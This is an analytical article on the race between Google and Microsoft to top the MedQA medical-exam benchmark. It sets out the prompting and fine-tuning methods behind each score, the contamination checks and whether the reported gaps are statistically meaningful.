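# The MedQA score race between Google's Med-PaLM and Microsoft's Medprompt

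## MedQA and the first scores from Google and Microsoft, December 2022 to May 2023

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the US. Researchers use it to estimate a language model's medical knowledge. Between December 2022 and April 2024, teams at Google and Microsoft published competing scores on it. Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May 2023. Microsoft reached 90.2% that November with Medprompt, a method for prompting OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4. Google's Med-Gemini reached 91.1% in April 2024. The Google papers had dozens of authors, including Vivek Natarajan as a senior author. Harsha Nori and Eric Horvitz were the corresponding authors at Microsoft.

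Google trained a general model further on medical material, while Microsoft left a general model unchanged and worked on the prompt. Their scores are therefore evidence about whether a medical AI system needs medical training at all, as well as about which company was ahead.

### The question set

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA as a challenge for systems that search textbooks and answer from what they find. The US part has 12,723 questions, split at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. The scores in this race are percentages of those 1,273 test questions, so one question changes a score by about 0.08 percentage points. To stay within fair-use law, Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four, so guessing yields 25%. Their best system scored 36.7%.

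One of their sample questions describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but on a recent trip to Cancun he had unprotected sex with someone else. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The examinee must choose the most likely cause from chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer is chlamydia. The mother's arthritis was presumably included to make lupus seem plausible. In a sample of 100 US questions, Jin and colleagues counted 98 that described a patient, as this one does, and two that asked for a single fact.

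These questions come mostly from test-preparation material, not from the licensing exam itself. Jin and colleagues describe their source as the medical board exams, with real and mock questions mixed, but the US websites in their appendix are the test-preparation services Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. In a statement of 10 February 2023, USMLE (2023) said that MedQA used preparation material from an unaffiliated third party and that the evidence did not yet support claims that AI could pass the exam. Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the exam, made a similar point about the data in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023). They noted that MedQA includes some public USMLE sample questions but that the vast majority came from preparation sites. They also pointed out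 that Google's researchers called the set USMLE questions in one place and, more accurately, USMLE-style in another.

The distinction matters because MedQA scores are usually compared with the exam's pass mark. According to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*, examinees typically need to answer about 60% of items correctly, though the exact figure varies by Step and test form. That figure applies to official test forms, whose makers control their difficulty, and MedQA may be easier or harder. As Yaneva and colleagues argue, a MedQA score is no basis for saying that a model would pass the exam.

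### Google's opening scores

In December 2022, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* that Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA. Flan-PaLM is a version of Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM with extra training in following instructions. The previous best they knew of was 50.3%, from PubMedGPT, a much smaller model trained only on biomedical text. The journal version of the paper, published in 2023, adds a score of 62.0% for Flan-PaLM on a harder, five-option form of the test, so a quoted MedQA score may refer to either form.

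Flan-PaLM's score of 67.6% depended on three prompting techniques, none of which changes the model itself. Few-shot prompting places a few solved examples before the question; "5-shot" means five examples and "zero-shot" means none. Chain-of-thought prompting adds reasoning to those examples, and the model then writes out its own reasoning before it answers. With self-consistency, researchers sample several of these chains of reasoning for the same question (Google used 11) and take the most common answer.

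Flan-PaLM was much weaker at writing long answers to the health questions that ordinary people ask. Clinicians judged only 61.9% of its answers to be in line with scientific consensus, against 92.9% for answers written by clinicians. To improve these answers, Google adapted Flan-PaLM into Med-PaLM by instruction prompt tuning, a light form of adaptation that needs only a few example answers. The share in line with consensus rose to 92.6%, and the share that raters thought could lead to harm fell from 29.7% to 5.8%. But Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA, slightly below Flan-PaLM, which was an early sign that the exam and the clinicians' ratings were measuring different things.

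Google emphasized the pass mark. Google Research's *Med-PaLM* page calls Med-PaLM the first AI system to pass on USMLE-style questions and credits it with 67.6%, but that was Flan-PaLM's score. The claim to be first is also uncertain. Valentin Liévin and two colleagues reported 60.2% for OpenAI's Codex by pooling 100 chains of thought per question. With a pass mark of "approximately 60 percent", it is hard to say whether Codex passed.

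### GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2, March to May 2023

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023, the month of its annual health event, The Check Up. The paper with the details appeared in May. According to *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology*, Google claimed in March that the model scored 85% on licensing-style questions, which was 18% better than Med-PaLM and at an "expert doctor level".

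Microsoft's results followed six days later, on 20 March. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, a general model with no specialised medical training, using deliberately simple prompts. GPT-4 answered each question once, giving only the letter of an option and writing no chain of thought. It scored 81.4% with five examples drawn at random from the other questions in the set, and 78.9% with no examples, still 11 points above Flan-PaLM's best. Flan-PaLM's most comparable score to the five-example result was 60.3%, with few-shot examples alone.

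Nori and colleagues also tested whether the choice of examples mattered. Google had worked with clinicians to choose its examples, and when Microsoft gave them to GPT-4, the model's MedQA score rose slightly, to 82.3%. On two other medical question sets, the clinicians' examples did slightly worse than random ones, so Nori and colleagues concluded that expert selection might no longer be necessary. They left more elaborate prompting to future work, which became Medprompt.

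Microsoft's researchers relied mainly on official self-assessment papers, bought from the exam's own board, rather than on MedQA. GPT-4 answered 86.7% of the 2,173 questions correctly when given five examples, and it also scored 86.7% on the free official sample exam. Both sets include questions that refer to pictures, which the text-only model could not process. These scores are better evidence of how GPT-4 might do on the real exam than any MedQA score, although they too leave out the interactive patient simulations in Step 3.

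On 12 April the Microsoft team added results for GPT-4-base, the model before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. The team had access to this version, but OpenAI did not release it as a product. GPT-4-base scored 86.1% on MedQA with five examples, nearly five points above the released GPT-4. The safety and instruction training seems to have reduced exam accuracy somewhat.

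Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) published the full account of Google's new model, Med-PaLM 2, in May, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. They reported a top score of 86.5% and called it a new state of the art, meaning the best published score to date. Med-PaLM 2 led GPT-4-base by 0.4 points, or five questions out of 1,273. The journal version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), added 95% confidence intervals, which overlap almost entirely: 84.5 to 88.3 for Med-PaLM 2 and 84.1 to 88.0 for GPT-4-base. Across the nine multiple-choice sets that Google used from MultiMedQA, its wider suite of medical questions, Med-PaLM 2's best scores were higher than GPT-4-base's on four, lower on four and equal on one.

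Being first evidently mattered to Google. In its Med-PaLM 2 paper, the caption to the table comparing the models gives the dates as 14 March for Med-PaLM 2 ("first announced"), 20 March for GPT-4 and 12 April for GPT-4-base. The 2025 journal version keeps these dates. But 14 March is when Google announced the model, and the score on record from that month is 85%. That is higher than the 81.4% Microsoft reported for GPT-4 the following week, but lower than the 86.1% for GPT-4-base. Google did not publish Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% until May, so by published scores GPT-4-base held the record for about a month.

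| Made public | Model | Method | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | Chain of thought, self-consistency | 67.6% |
| 14 March 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Announcement only | 85% |
| 20 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 5-shot | 81.4% |
| 12 April 2023 | GPT-4-base | 5-shot | 86.1% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, general version | 5-shot | 79.7% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, general version | Chain of thought, self-consistency | 83.7% |
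| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, general version | Ensemble refinement | 85.4% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, tuned on MedQA only | Best result | 86.5% |

### What went into the 86.5%

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM. This meant training the model further on chosen examples, which changed its internal parameters. The examples included all 10,178 MedQA training questions and 182,822 questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams. The team gave each source 37.5% of the training mix. Since MedMCQA has about 18 times as many questions, each MedQA question appeared about 18 times as often as each MedMCQA one. The remaining quarter came from 64 examples of long answers to consumers' questions.

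Training on a benchmark's training questions is standard practice and does not expose the test questions. But Jin and colleagues had divided a single pool of questions at random, so this training gives the model practice on material from the same preparation sites and in the same format as the test. GPT-4 was not deliberately given this practice.

Google's other ingredient was a new prompting method, ensemble refinement. For each test question it runs as follows.

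1. The model receives a few solved examples with reasoning, then the question. The researchers sample 11 responses, each with an explanation and an answer. The sampling has some randomness in it, so the responses differ.
2. The model receives the same prompt and question again, now with all 11 responses attached, and writes a refined explanation and answer. The researchers repeat this step 33 times.
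3. The most common of the 33 refined answers becomes the final answer.

Self-consistency would have counted votes among the original 11 responses. If seven of them chose lupus and four chose chlamydia, lupus would win, however poor the reasoning behind it. Under ensemble refinement, the model reads the reasoning for both answers before it answers again, so a well-argued minority answer can win. The method takes 44 responses per question, or about 56,000 for the whole test, compared with 1,273 for plain 5-shot prompting. Google said it used the method only on multiple-choice questions because of the computation required.

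The 86.5% came from a separate version of Med-PaLM 2 that Google had fine-tuned on MedQA alone and had not adapted for answering consumers' questions. Most of the paper is about the general Med-PaLM 2, whose long answers the physicians rated. That model scored 85.4% with ensemble refinement, 83.7% with chain of thought and self-consistency, and 79.7% with plain 5-shot prompting.

Med-PaLM 2's 79.7% is below the 81.4% that GPT-4 scored with the same style of prompting. A slightly closer comparison is possible because Google's 5-shot prompts reused the clinician-picked examples from 2022, which Microsoft had also tried on GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 82.3% with those examples, so the model without medical training was ahead by 2.6 points on what is probably the closest match between the two papers. Each score has a margin of error of around two points either way, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4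 was better. It is rather stronger evidence against reading the headline result as a victory for medical fine-tuning. Med-PaLM 2's entire lead came from ensemble refinement and the MedQA-only version, and nobody had yet tried comparable prompting on GPT-4.

### Had the models seen the questions?

MedQA's questions came from public websites, and language models train on web text. If the training data included test questions, a problem known as contamination, a model could score well through memorization. Both teams checked for contamination, using methods that depended on what they had access to.

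Google could search PaLM 2's training data for the test questions. Singhal and colleagues counted a question as overlapping if all of it, or a stretch of at least 512 characters, appeared in any training document. They found 12 such questions out of 1,273, or 0.9%. Med-PaLM 2 got 91.7% of those right and 85.3% of the others, so excluding the 12 barely changes its overall score. When they lowered the minimum to 120 characters, the overlap rose to 11.15% of the questions, again with no significant difference in accuracy. These results are fairly reassuring, but the search did not establish whether the correct answer appeared alongside the question, and matching exact text would miss reworded questions.

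The details of GPT-4's training data were not public, so Nori and colleagues had to test for memorization from the outside. Their method, MELD (memorization effects Levenshtein detector), cuts each question in half, gives the model the opening half and asks it to continue. It then compares the continuation with the real second half by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that would turn one text into the other:

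similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ largest possible edit distance)

A similarity of 0.95 or more counts as a near-exact match. GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a well-known reading test, with 99% overlap 17% of the time, but its overlap with the official USMLE materials never reached 50%.

A match is good evidence that a model has memorized a text, but the absence of one proves little, since a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it. "Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems" states that GPT-4 could still have seen the material. The paper's MELD results for medical questions cover the official USMLE materials, much of which is behind a paywall, but not MedQA, where the risk of prior exposure was greater. In the 2025 version of their paper, Singhal and colleagues cite the lack of any overlap measure for GPT-4 as a reason why comparisons with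 it are not straightforward. This objection is fair and applies to both the 81.4% and the 86.1%.

### The physicians' ratings

Google wrote that exam benchmarks don't show whether a model gives safe, factual answers to questions that call for nuance, so it also asked physicians to compare long answers. For each of 1,066 consumer medical questions, the raters compared an answer from Med-PaLM 2 with one from a physician, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria, including reasoning, likelihood of harm and agreement with medical consensus. On medical consensus, they preferred the model's answer 72.9% of the time. The physicians' answers did better on the ninth criterion, which was whether an answer contained inaccurate or irrelevant material.

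Length may explain part of this. In a smaller set of 140 questions, the median Med-PaLM 2 answer was 794 characters long and the median physician answer was about 338. A longer answer is less likely to leave something out and more likely to include something it shouldn't, which is roughly the pattern the raters reported. The physicians also wrote for an unspecified lay reader, with no clinical scenario to work from.

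The journal version of the Med-PaLM 2 paper added a small pilot using harder questions, which specialist doctors had sent to a consultation service while treating patients. Specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of generalist physicians 65% of the time, while generalists rated the two about equally. Both groups preferred specialists' answers to the model's in about 60% of comparisons.

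## Medprompt passes 90%, November 2023

By mid-2023, Google had tested a medically trained model with elaborate prompting, and Microsoft had tested GPT-4 with hardly any. Microsoft then worked on the prompt. That November, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA with a method called Medprompt. Eric Horvitz announced the result on 28 November in Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* (2023). He wrote that it was the first MedQA score above 90%, that Medprompt had the best reported results on all nine MultiMedQA sets, and that its error rate on MedQA was 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's.

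The 27% is the relative drop in the error rate, from 13.5% for Med-PaLM 2 to 9.8% for Medprompt, a difference of 3.7 points. Medprompt got about 125 of the 1,273 questions wrong, compared with about 172 for Med-PaLM 2. That 47-question lead is far more convincing than Med-PaLM 2's five-question lead over GPT-4-base in May. Each score has a margin of error of two points or slightly less either way, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap.

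The claim about the nine sets is correct if a tie counts. Google and Microsoft both scored 95.2% on professional medicine, and Medprompt led by one question out of 500 on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts.

| Question set | Med-PaLM 2, ensemble refinement | Med-PaLM 2, best result | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.4% | 86.5% | 90.2% |
| PubMedQA | 75.0% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
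| MedMCQA | 72.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| Clinical knowledge | 88.7% | 88.7% | 95.8% |
| Medical genetics | 92.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Anatomy | 84.4% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| Professional medicine | 92.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| College biology | 95.8% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| College medicine | 83.2% | 83.2% | 89.0% |

Microsoft used one method throughout but compared its scores with Google's best result on each dataset, which Google had selected from several approaches. Singhal and colleagues also published results for ensemble refinement alone, which allow a fairer comparison. Medprompt beats those results on all nine datasets, and its lead on PubMedQA grows from 0.2 points to 7.

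### How Medprompt works

Medprompt has a preparation stage that runs once and an answering stage that runs for every test question. The preparation stage uses MedQA's training questions, whose correct answers are known.

1. An embedding model from OpenAI converts each training question into a vector, a list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. GPT-4 reads the question and its options, writes out its reasoning and chooses an answer.
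3. If the answer is wrong, the program discards the question. If it is right, the program stores the question with its vector, reasoning and answer.
4. When a test question arrives, the embedding model converts that too, and the program retrieves the five stored questions with the closest vectors.
5. GPT-4 receives those five solved examples, followed by the test question with its options in a random order. It writes out its reasoning and answers.
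6. The program runs step 5 five times, reshuffling the options each time, and the most common answer wins.

"Closest" in step 4 has an exact definition. For two vectors A and B,

distance = 1 − (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

where A · B is the dot product and |A| and |B| are the vectors' lengths. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction, and it increases as the angle between them widens.

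Nori and colleagues illustrate step 2 with a training question about a 22-year-old marathon runner who gets pain in the right ribs on long runs. An examination finds a problem with how the fourth and fifth ribs move when the runner breathes out. The options for the muscle most useful in correcting it are the anterior scalene, latissimus dorsi, pectoralis minor and quadratus lumborum. The correct answer is pectoralis minor. Google's expert-written explanation is only that this is the one muscle of the four that starts from the third to fifth ribs. In its longer explanation, GPT-4 first names a muscle that would be more directly involved but isn't among the options, then chooses pectoralis minor because it attaches to the affected ribs and can pull them down during exhalation.

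That last detail looks wrong. Anatomy textbooks describe pectoralis minor as raising those ribs when the shoulder blade is fixed. But GPT-4's final answer is correct, so the question would pass the filter along with its faulty reasoning. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen because the filter checks only the answer. They are also inconsistent about whether GPT-4 is given the correct answer while it writes. Two passages suggest that it is, but the prompt template omits the answer, and the filter would remove very little if GPT-4 already had it.

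Suppose a test question (invented here, as are the votes) describes a swimmer with a similar problem at a different rib. The program would probably retrieve the marathon runner's case as one of its five examples. GPT-4 then answers the question five times. The anterior scalene wins if GPT-4 chooses it four times and latissimus dorsi once, in the run where latissimus dorsi happened to be listed first.

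Medprompt shuffles the answer options because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list, whatever the options are. If the order never changed, all five votes could share the same bias. Shuffling spreads the bias across the options and makes the five lines of reasoning more varied.

### Which parts mattered

The Microsoft team ran an ablation study to see what each part of Medprompt contributed. They started with a bare question, added the parts one at a time, and published the scores in a chart.

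| Prompt | MedQA score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples added | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4's own reasoning added to the examples | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Similar examples in place of random ones | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| Vote over five shuffled runs | 90.2% | +1.8 |

According to the paper's text, the reasoning added 3.4 points, and the examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 points each. The chart shows 1.8 points for the vote. The text's figure probably comes from a larger version of Medprompt, with 20 examples and 11 votes, which scored 90.6%, 2.2 points above 88.4%. If so, the figure also includes the effect of 15 more examples.

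These gains also depend on the order in which the team added the parts. For example, voting helps most when the runs disagree, so its gain might have been larger or smaller if the team had added it before the reasoning. Nori and colleagues say that their order was subjective and that the figures are approximations. Shapley values would be more principled because they average a part's contribution over every possible order, but calculating them requires testing every combination of parts, which the team left to future work.

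In March, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft had asked GPT-4 to "think step by step" on the official sample exam, without giving it solved examples, and found no benefit. They suspected that a different prompt might do better. In November, the gain came from examples that contained reasoning, and who wrote the reasoning seems to have mattered. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8% using the expert-written reasoning from Google's Med-PaLM 2 work and 86.9% using reasoning it had written itself.

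The 83.8% is almost the same as the 83.9% that GPT-4 scored with random examples and no reasoning, so the experts' explanations seem to have added nothing, although the examples were different. Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's longer, more detailed explanations may suit the model better, or that the experts' explanations contain assumptions that don't hold for every question. They did not test either idea. The rib example shows that GPT-4's explanations can be more useful as prompts without being more accurate.

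None of Medprompt's parts is specific to medicine. The team also tested it on two sets of nursing questions and six non-medical subjects, including law, accounting and philosophy. There it raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over asking the question alone, compared with 7.1 points on the medical sets. Microsoft's later post *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4 with a modified version of Medprompt scored 90.10% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, against 90.04% for Google's Gemini Ultra. These results suggest that Medprompt mostly helps GPT-4 use knowledge it already has, whatever the subject.

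### The held-out check

Trying many prompts on the same questions and keeping the best one can inflate the score, because the winning prompt may happen to suit those questions. This overfitting can happen even when the model doesn't change. To guard against it, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each question set and didn't look at it until they had finished designing the method.

Averaged over the nine sets, Medprompt scored 91.3% on the held-out questions and 90.6% on the others. (The second figure matches the larger version's MedQA score only by coincidence.) It scored higher on the held-out portion in six of the nine sets. The 0.7-point difference means little because some of those portions were tiny (a fifth of the genetics set is only 20 questions). But the held-out scores were no lower on average, which suggests that the prompt was not badly overfitted.

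The check on held-out questions cannot detect contamination. Those questions had been public for as long as the rest, so if GPT-4's training data included MedQA questions, it probably included some from both groups. Nori and colleagues say that this concern remains.

### GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo?

The Medprompt paper calls its model just GPT-4 and reports a nine-point gain over simple prompting, from 81.4% to 90.2%. The 81.4% dates from March 2023, when Microsoft tested the first release of GPT-4. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) wrote in *From Medprompt to o1* that the original Medprompt had run on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. *Steering at the Frontier* labels its model GPT-4-1106, which is also the November version.

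The 81.4% came from the first release, according to a note under the follow-up's table of results, although the table puts the score in a column headed "GPT-4-Turbo". The note must be right, since the score is eight months older than GPT-4 Turbo.

The ablation scores also suggest a change of model. The paper says its baselines came from the March study, but the numbers differ. With no examples, GPT-4 scored 78.9% in March and 81.7% in the November chart. With five random examples, the scores were 81.4% and 83.9%. The prompts were nominally the same. Small changes in the set-up could account for some of the increase, but a newer model is the most natural explanation.

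So the nine-point gain very probably came from both a new model and a new prompt. If the 83.9% came from GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt added 6.3 points to simple five-example prompting, and the other 2.5 points came from the model or the set-up. The 2024 follow-up's claim that Medprompt cut errors on MedQA by nearly half has the same problem. The cut is 47% from a baseline of 81.4%, but 39% from a baseline of 83.9%. Both are still large improvements for a method that leaves the model unchanged.

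The 27% reduction is relative to Med-PaLM 2, so the arithmetic is unaffected. But Microsoft was comparing a model from November with one that Google had announced in March. Microsoft's evidence on contamination is also weaker, because the March memorization tests that the Medprompt paper cites were run on the earlier release of GPT-4.

### Was the comparison with Med-PaLM 2 fair?

Microsoft emphasized that Medprompt was efficient. It makes five calls to the model for each test question, while ensemble refinement makes 44. Over the whole test, that is 6,365 calls against about 56,000. However, that count excludes the preparation stage, in which GPT-4 writes reasoning for MedQA's 10,178 training questions. One pass through those would bring Medprompt's total to about 16,500 calls, or 13 per test question.

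The total may have been higher. Nori and colleagues say that they also shuffled the options of each training question "some number of times" and had GPT-4 write reasoning for each version. With five versions of each question, the total would be about 57,000 calls, roughly the same as Google's. But this preparation is done only once, and Google's 44 calls also leave out a one-time step, the fine-tuning of Med-PaLM 2. Microsoft's comparison is reasonable for a system that answers many questions, but less so as an account of what it took to produce the 90.2% score.

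Medprompt was also more expensive than simple prompting. A full MedQA run with GPT-4 Turbo cost about $200 with Medprompt and about $5 with only the question in the prompt, according to a chart in Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* (2024).

Microsoft's other main point, that it used no fine-tuning and no medical experts, is true. But Nori and colleagues go too far when they say that automated reasoning removes the dependence on medical datasets, because Medprompt takes its examples from MedQA's training questions and the filter needs their answer key. Google had trained its model on the same questions, while Microsoft looked them up when they were needed. Both systems could therefore draw on thousands of practice questions in the same style as the test, whereas in March Microsoft had given GPT-4 at most five solved examples with each question.

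This advantage was probably small, since choosing similar examples from the pool of 10,000 solved questions added only 1.1 points. GPT-4 had already scored 86.9%, slightly above Med-PaLM 2's best, with five fixed examples, its own reasoning and one call per question.

A larger gap in the evidence is that Microsoft never ran Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2. Without that test, there is no way to know whether Med-PaLM 2 would have gained as much from Medprompt as GPT-4 did, and perhaps passed it. Microsoft could not easily have done the test, because Google did not release the model's weights, the parameters outsiders would need to run it. Singhal and colleagues give safety, intellectual property and commercial reasons for this. Microsoft, by contrast, published scripts for repeating its results, and outsiders could pay to use GPT-4.

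GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the expert-written reasoning examples that Google had used with Med-PaLM 2. Google's general version of Med-PaLM 2 scored 83.7% with chain of thought and self-consistency, which took a vote over 11 answers. The vote helped Google's score, and a newer model probably helped Microsoft's. This suggests that the two models were about equal and that most of Medprompt's lead came from better prompting.

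The answer to the question in Microsoft's title is therefore a qualified yes, because a general model did outscore a medically tuned one. Finding out whether medical tuning is worth doing would require testing one base model with and without the tuning, under the same prompt. Nori and colleagues did not run that experiment, and they accept that fine-tuning and prompting might work well together. They also warn that the scores do not show that the method would be useful in medical practice.

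### Google's response

The journal version of the Med-PaLM 2 paper appeared in January 2025, more than a year after Medprompt, and was the obvious place for a reply. Singhal and colleagues do not discuss Medprompt there or cite it among their 63 references. Their main table still compares Med-PaLM 2 with Microsoft's results from March and April 2023. They acknowledge that newer models had changed the field but still list a state-of-the-art result on MedQA among their contributions, although Medprompt had beaten it long before.

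They did respond to Microsoft's earlier work on contamination by recommending a search of the training data, where possible, instead of testing the model from the outside. This is sound advice, but only OpenAI could follow it for GPT-4.

The journal version also adds a comparison with GPT-4, based on written answers instead of exam questions. Physicians rated the answers that Med-PaLM 2 and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 gave to 140 consumer health questions. The ratings were similar on most measures, but they judged Med-PaLM 2's answers less likely to cause harm. If that holds up, medical tuning may have benefits that MedQA doesn't measure.

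Vivek Natarajan and his co-authors seem not to have replied publicly to Medprompt outside Google's research papers. In April 2024, Google's *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* reported a MedQA score of 91.1%, 0.9 points above Medprompt's.

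## Med-Gemini's 91.1% and the scores that overtook it, 2024

Google's *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* reports a score of 91.1% for Med-Gemini-L 1.0, part of a new family of medical models. Google built this one for difficult text questions and others for images, heart traces and long patient records. It had again fine-tuned a general model on medical material, this time Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It also gave the model web access, which neither Med-PaLM 2 nor Medprompt had on MedQA.

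### Training on the model's own reasoning

MedQA's training questions come with the correct option but no explanation, so they don't show a model how to reason to the answer. Google's researchers blamed this for some of Med-PaLM 2's reasoning errors. Having experts write thousands of explanations would have been slow, so the team had the model write them, in a loop called self-training.

1. The researchers prepare ten expert explanations by hand, five that use web results and five that don't.
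2. For each training question, the model writes search queries, and a program fetches results from the web.
3. The model writes two explanations, one with the web results in its prompt and one without.
4. The researchers discard explanations that lead to a wrong answer and fine-tune the model on the rest.
5. The improved model writes a new set of explanations, and the loop repeats until its performance stops improving.

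Medprompt also used filtered explanations that the model itself wrote, but Microsoft put them in the prompt, while Google trained its model on such explanations.

Google's filter has the same weakness as Microsoft's, because it checks only the answer. One published example describes a 20-year-old woman with heavy periods who, like her mother, bruises easily. Her PTT, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, is 43 seconds. The correct answer is von Willebrand disease, an inherited bleeding disorder. Med-Gemini's explanation reaches that answer and treats 43 seconds as prolonged. But the web page in its prompt gives the normal PTT range as 60 to 70 seconds, and 30 to 40 seconds for a more sensitive version of the test. Laboratories commonly run the sensitive version and call it PTT, so the conclusion is probably sound. Still, the explanation doesn't address the mismatch, and the filter could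 not have detected it.

### Searching when the answers disagree

When Med-Gemini takes the test, it searches the web only if it seems unsure. Google calls this uncertainty-guided search.

1. The model answers the question several times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program measures how much the answers disagree. If the disagreement is below a set threshold, the most common answer is final.
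3. Otherwise, the model reads its conflicting answers and writes three search queries meant to resolve the conflict.
4. A search engine runs the queries, the program adds the results to the prompt, and the process returns to step 1.

Google allowed up to four rounds of this on MedQA. The measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that match a given option, and the sum runs over all the options chosen. The result is in bits and, with four options, ranges from 0, when every answer is the same, to 2, when the answers split evenly four ways.

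In a hypothetical example, the model answers the question about the woman's bleeding ten times. If nine answers are von Willebrand disease and one is haemophilia A, the entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. If the answers split five to five, the entropy is 1 bit, and a search is more likely. Google did not give the entropy threshold for a search or say how many answers the model sampled.

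Entropy measures disagreement between answers, so it can miss an error the model makes consistently. If the model wrongly chose haemophilia A all ten times, the entropy would be zero and the model would keep that answer without searching.

For this measure, Google cites a 1984 paper about Pathfinder, an early diagnostic program. That paper's first author, Eric Horvitz, was later the senior author on the Medprompt paper.

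### What the search added

In Google's ablation study, self-training raised the MedQA score by 3.2 points. Search then raised it from 87.2% to 91.1%, a gain of 3.9 points or about 50 questions, and the score rose in every round. Without search, Med-Gemini would have scored 0.7 points above Med-PaLM 2 and 3 points below Medprompt.

Google's lead over Microsoft thus depended on web search. Search is a reasonable feature of a medical system, since doctors look things up too, but it makes the comparison uneven. Medprompt had access only to solved training questions, and Google did not test GPT-4 with the same search tool.

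Web access also creates a new route for contamination. MedQA's questions came from public test-preparation sites, so a search could return a test question with its answer. Google's paper describes no check for this. The researchers acknowledge that they did not limit searches to authoritative medical sources or analyse the accuracy and relevance of the results.

The risk may be small, since the queries are meant to settle a point of disagreement rather than look up the whole question. But Med-Gemini led Medprompt by only 12 questions, so the lead would disappear if leaked answers accounted for 12 of the roughly 50 questions gained through search. Google could have checked the retrieved pages for test questions, much as it had checked PaLM 2's training data a year earlier.

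### Google's claims for the method

The paper's abstract compares Med-Gemini's 91.1% with the score of Google's own Med-PaLM 2, which was 4.6 points lower. *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, Google's blog post about the research (Corrado and Barral, 2024), makes the same comparison and never mentions Medprompt. The paper's results section gives the 0.9-point lead over Medprompt. There, Google's researchers describe Medprompt as "complex, specialized prompting" and argue that their own approach is more principled and extends more easily beyond MedQA.

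Med-Gemini's method is hardly simpler than Medprompt, because it needs repeated fine-tuning, a search engine and up to four rounds of answers. But Microsoft's tests of Medprompt outside medicine were all multiple-choice, while Google also tried its method on open-ended problems.

The main test was a set of 303 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). For each case, the model listed ten possible diagnoses. Med-Gemini's list included the correct one 72.3% of the time, compared with 59.1% for AMIE, an earlier Google system, and 50.0% for the best GPT-4 result. Its first choice was correct 30.7% of the time, against 29.2% for AMIE.

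The model contributed more to these results than the search, which accounted for only 4.0 points of the 13.2-point lead over AMIE. In 159 internal medicine cases, search raised the share of lists with the correct diagnosis from 64.8% to 74.8%. In 42 neurology cases, the share fell from 66.7% to 61.9% with search, but that is a difference of only two cases and may be chance. Contamination is a concern here too, since the journal publishes the diagnosis with each case.

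Google also tried the method on GeneTuring, a test of genomics knowledge, where Med-Gemini beat earlier models on seven of 12 parts. GeneGPT, a system connected to specialised databases, scores higher, according to the paper.

### Could 12 questions be luck?

Only one pair of whole numbers fits the published MedQA percentages: 1,160 correct answers for Med-Gemini and 1,148 for Medprompt. To judge whether a gap of 12 could be luck, treat the 1,273 questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the gap between two scores:

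standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, and n is the number of questions. For Med-Gemini and Medprompt, the standard error is about 1.2 points, which is larger than the 0.9-point lead. Two equally good systems would differ by at least 0.9 points about 40% of the time.

| Comparison | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Medprompt over Med-PaLM 2 | 3.7 points | 2.9 |
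| Medprompt over Med-Gemini without search | 3.0 points | 2.4 |
| Med-Gemini with search over Medprompt | 0.9 points | 0.8 |

A gap of more than about two standard errors usually counts as evidence of a real difference. By that standard, Medprompt clearly beat Med-PaLM 2, but Med-Gemini did not clearly beat Medprompt.

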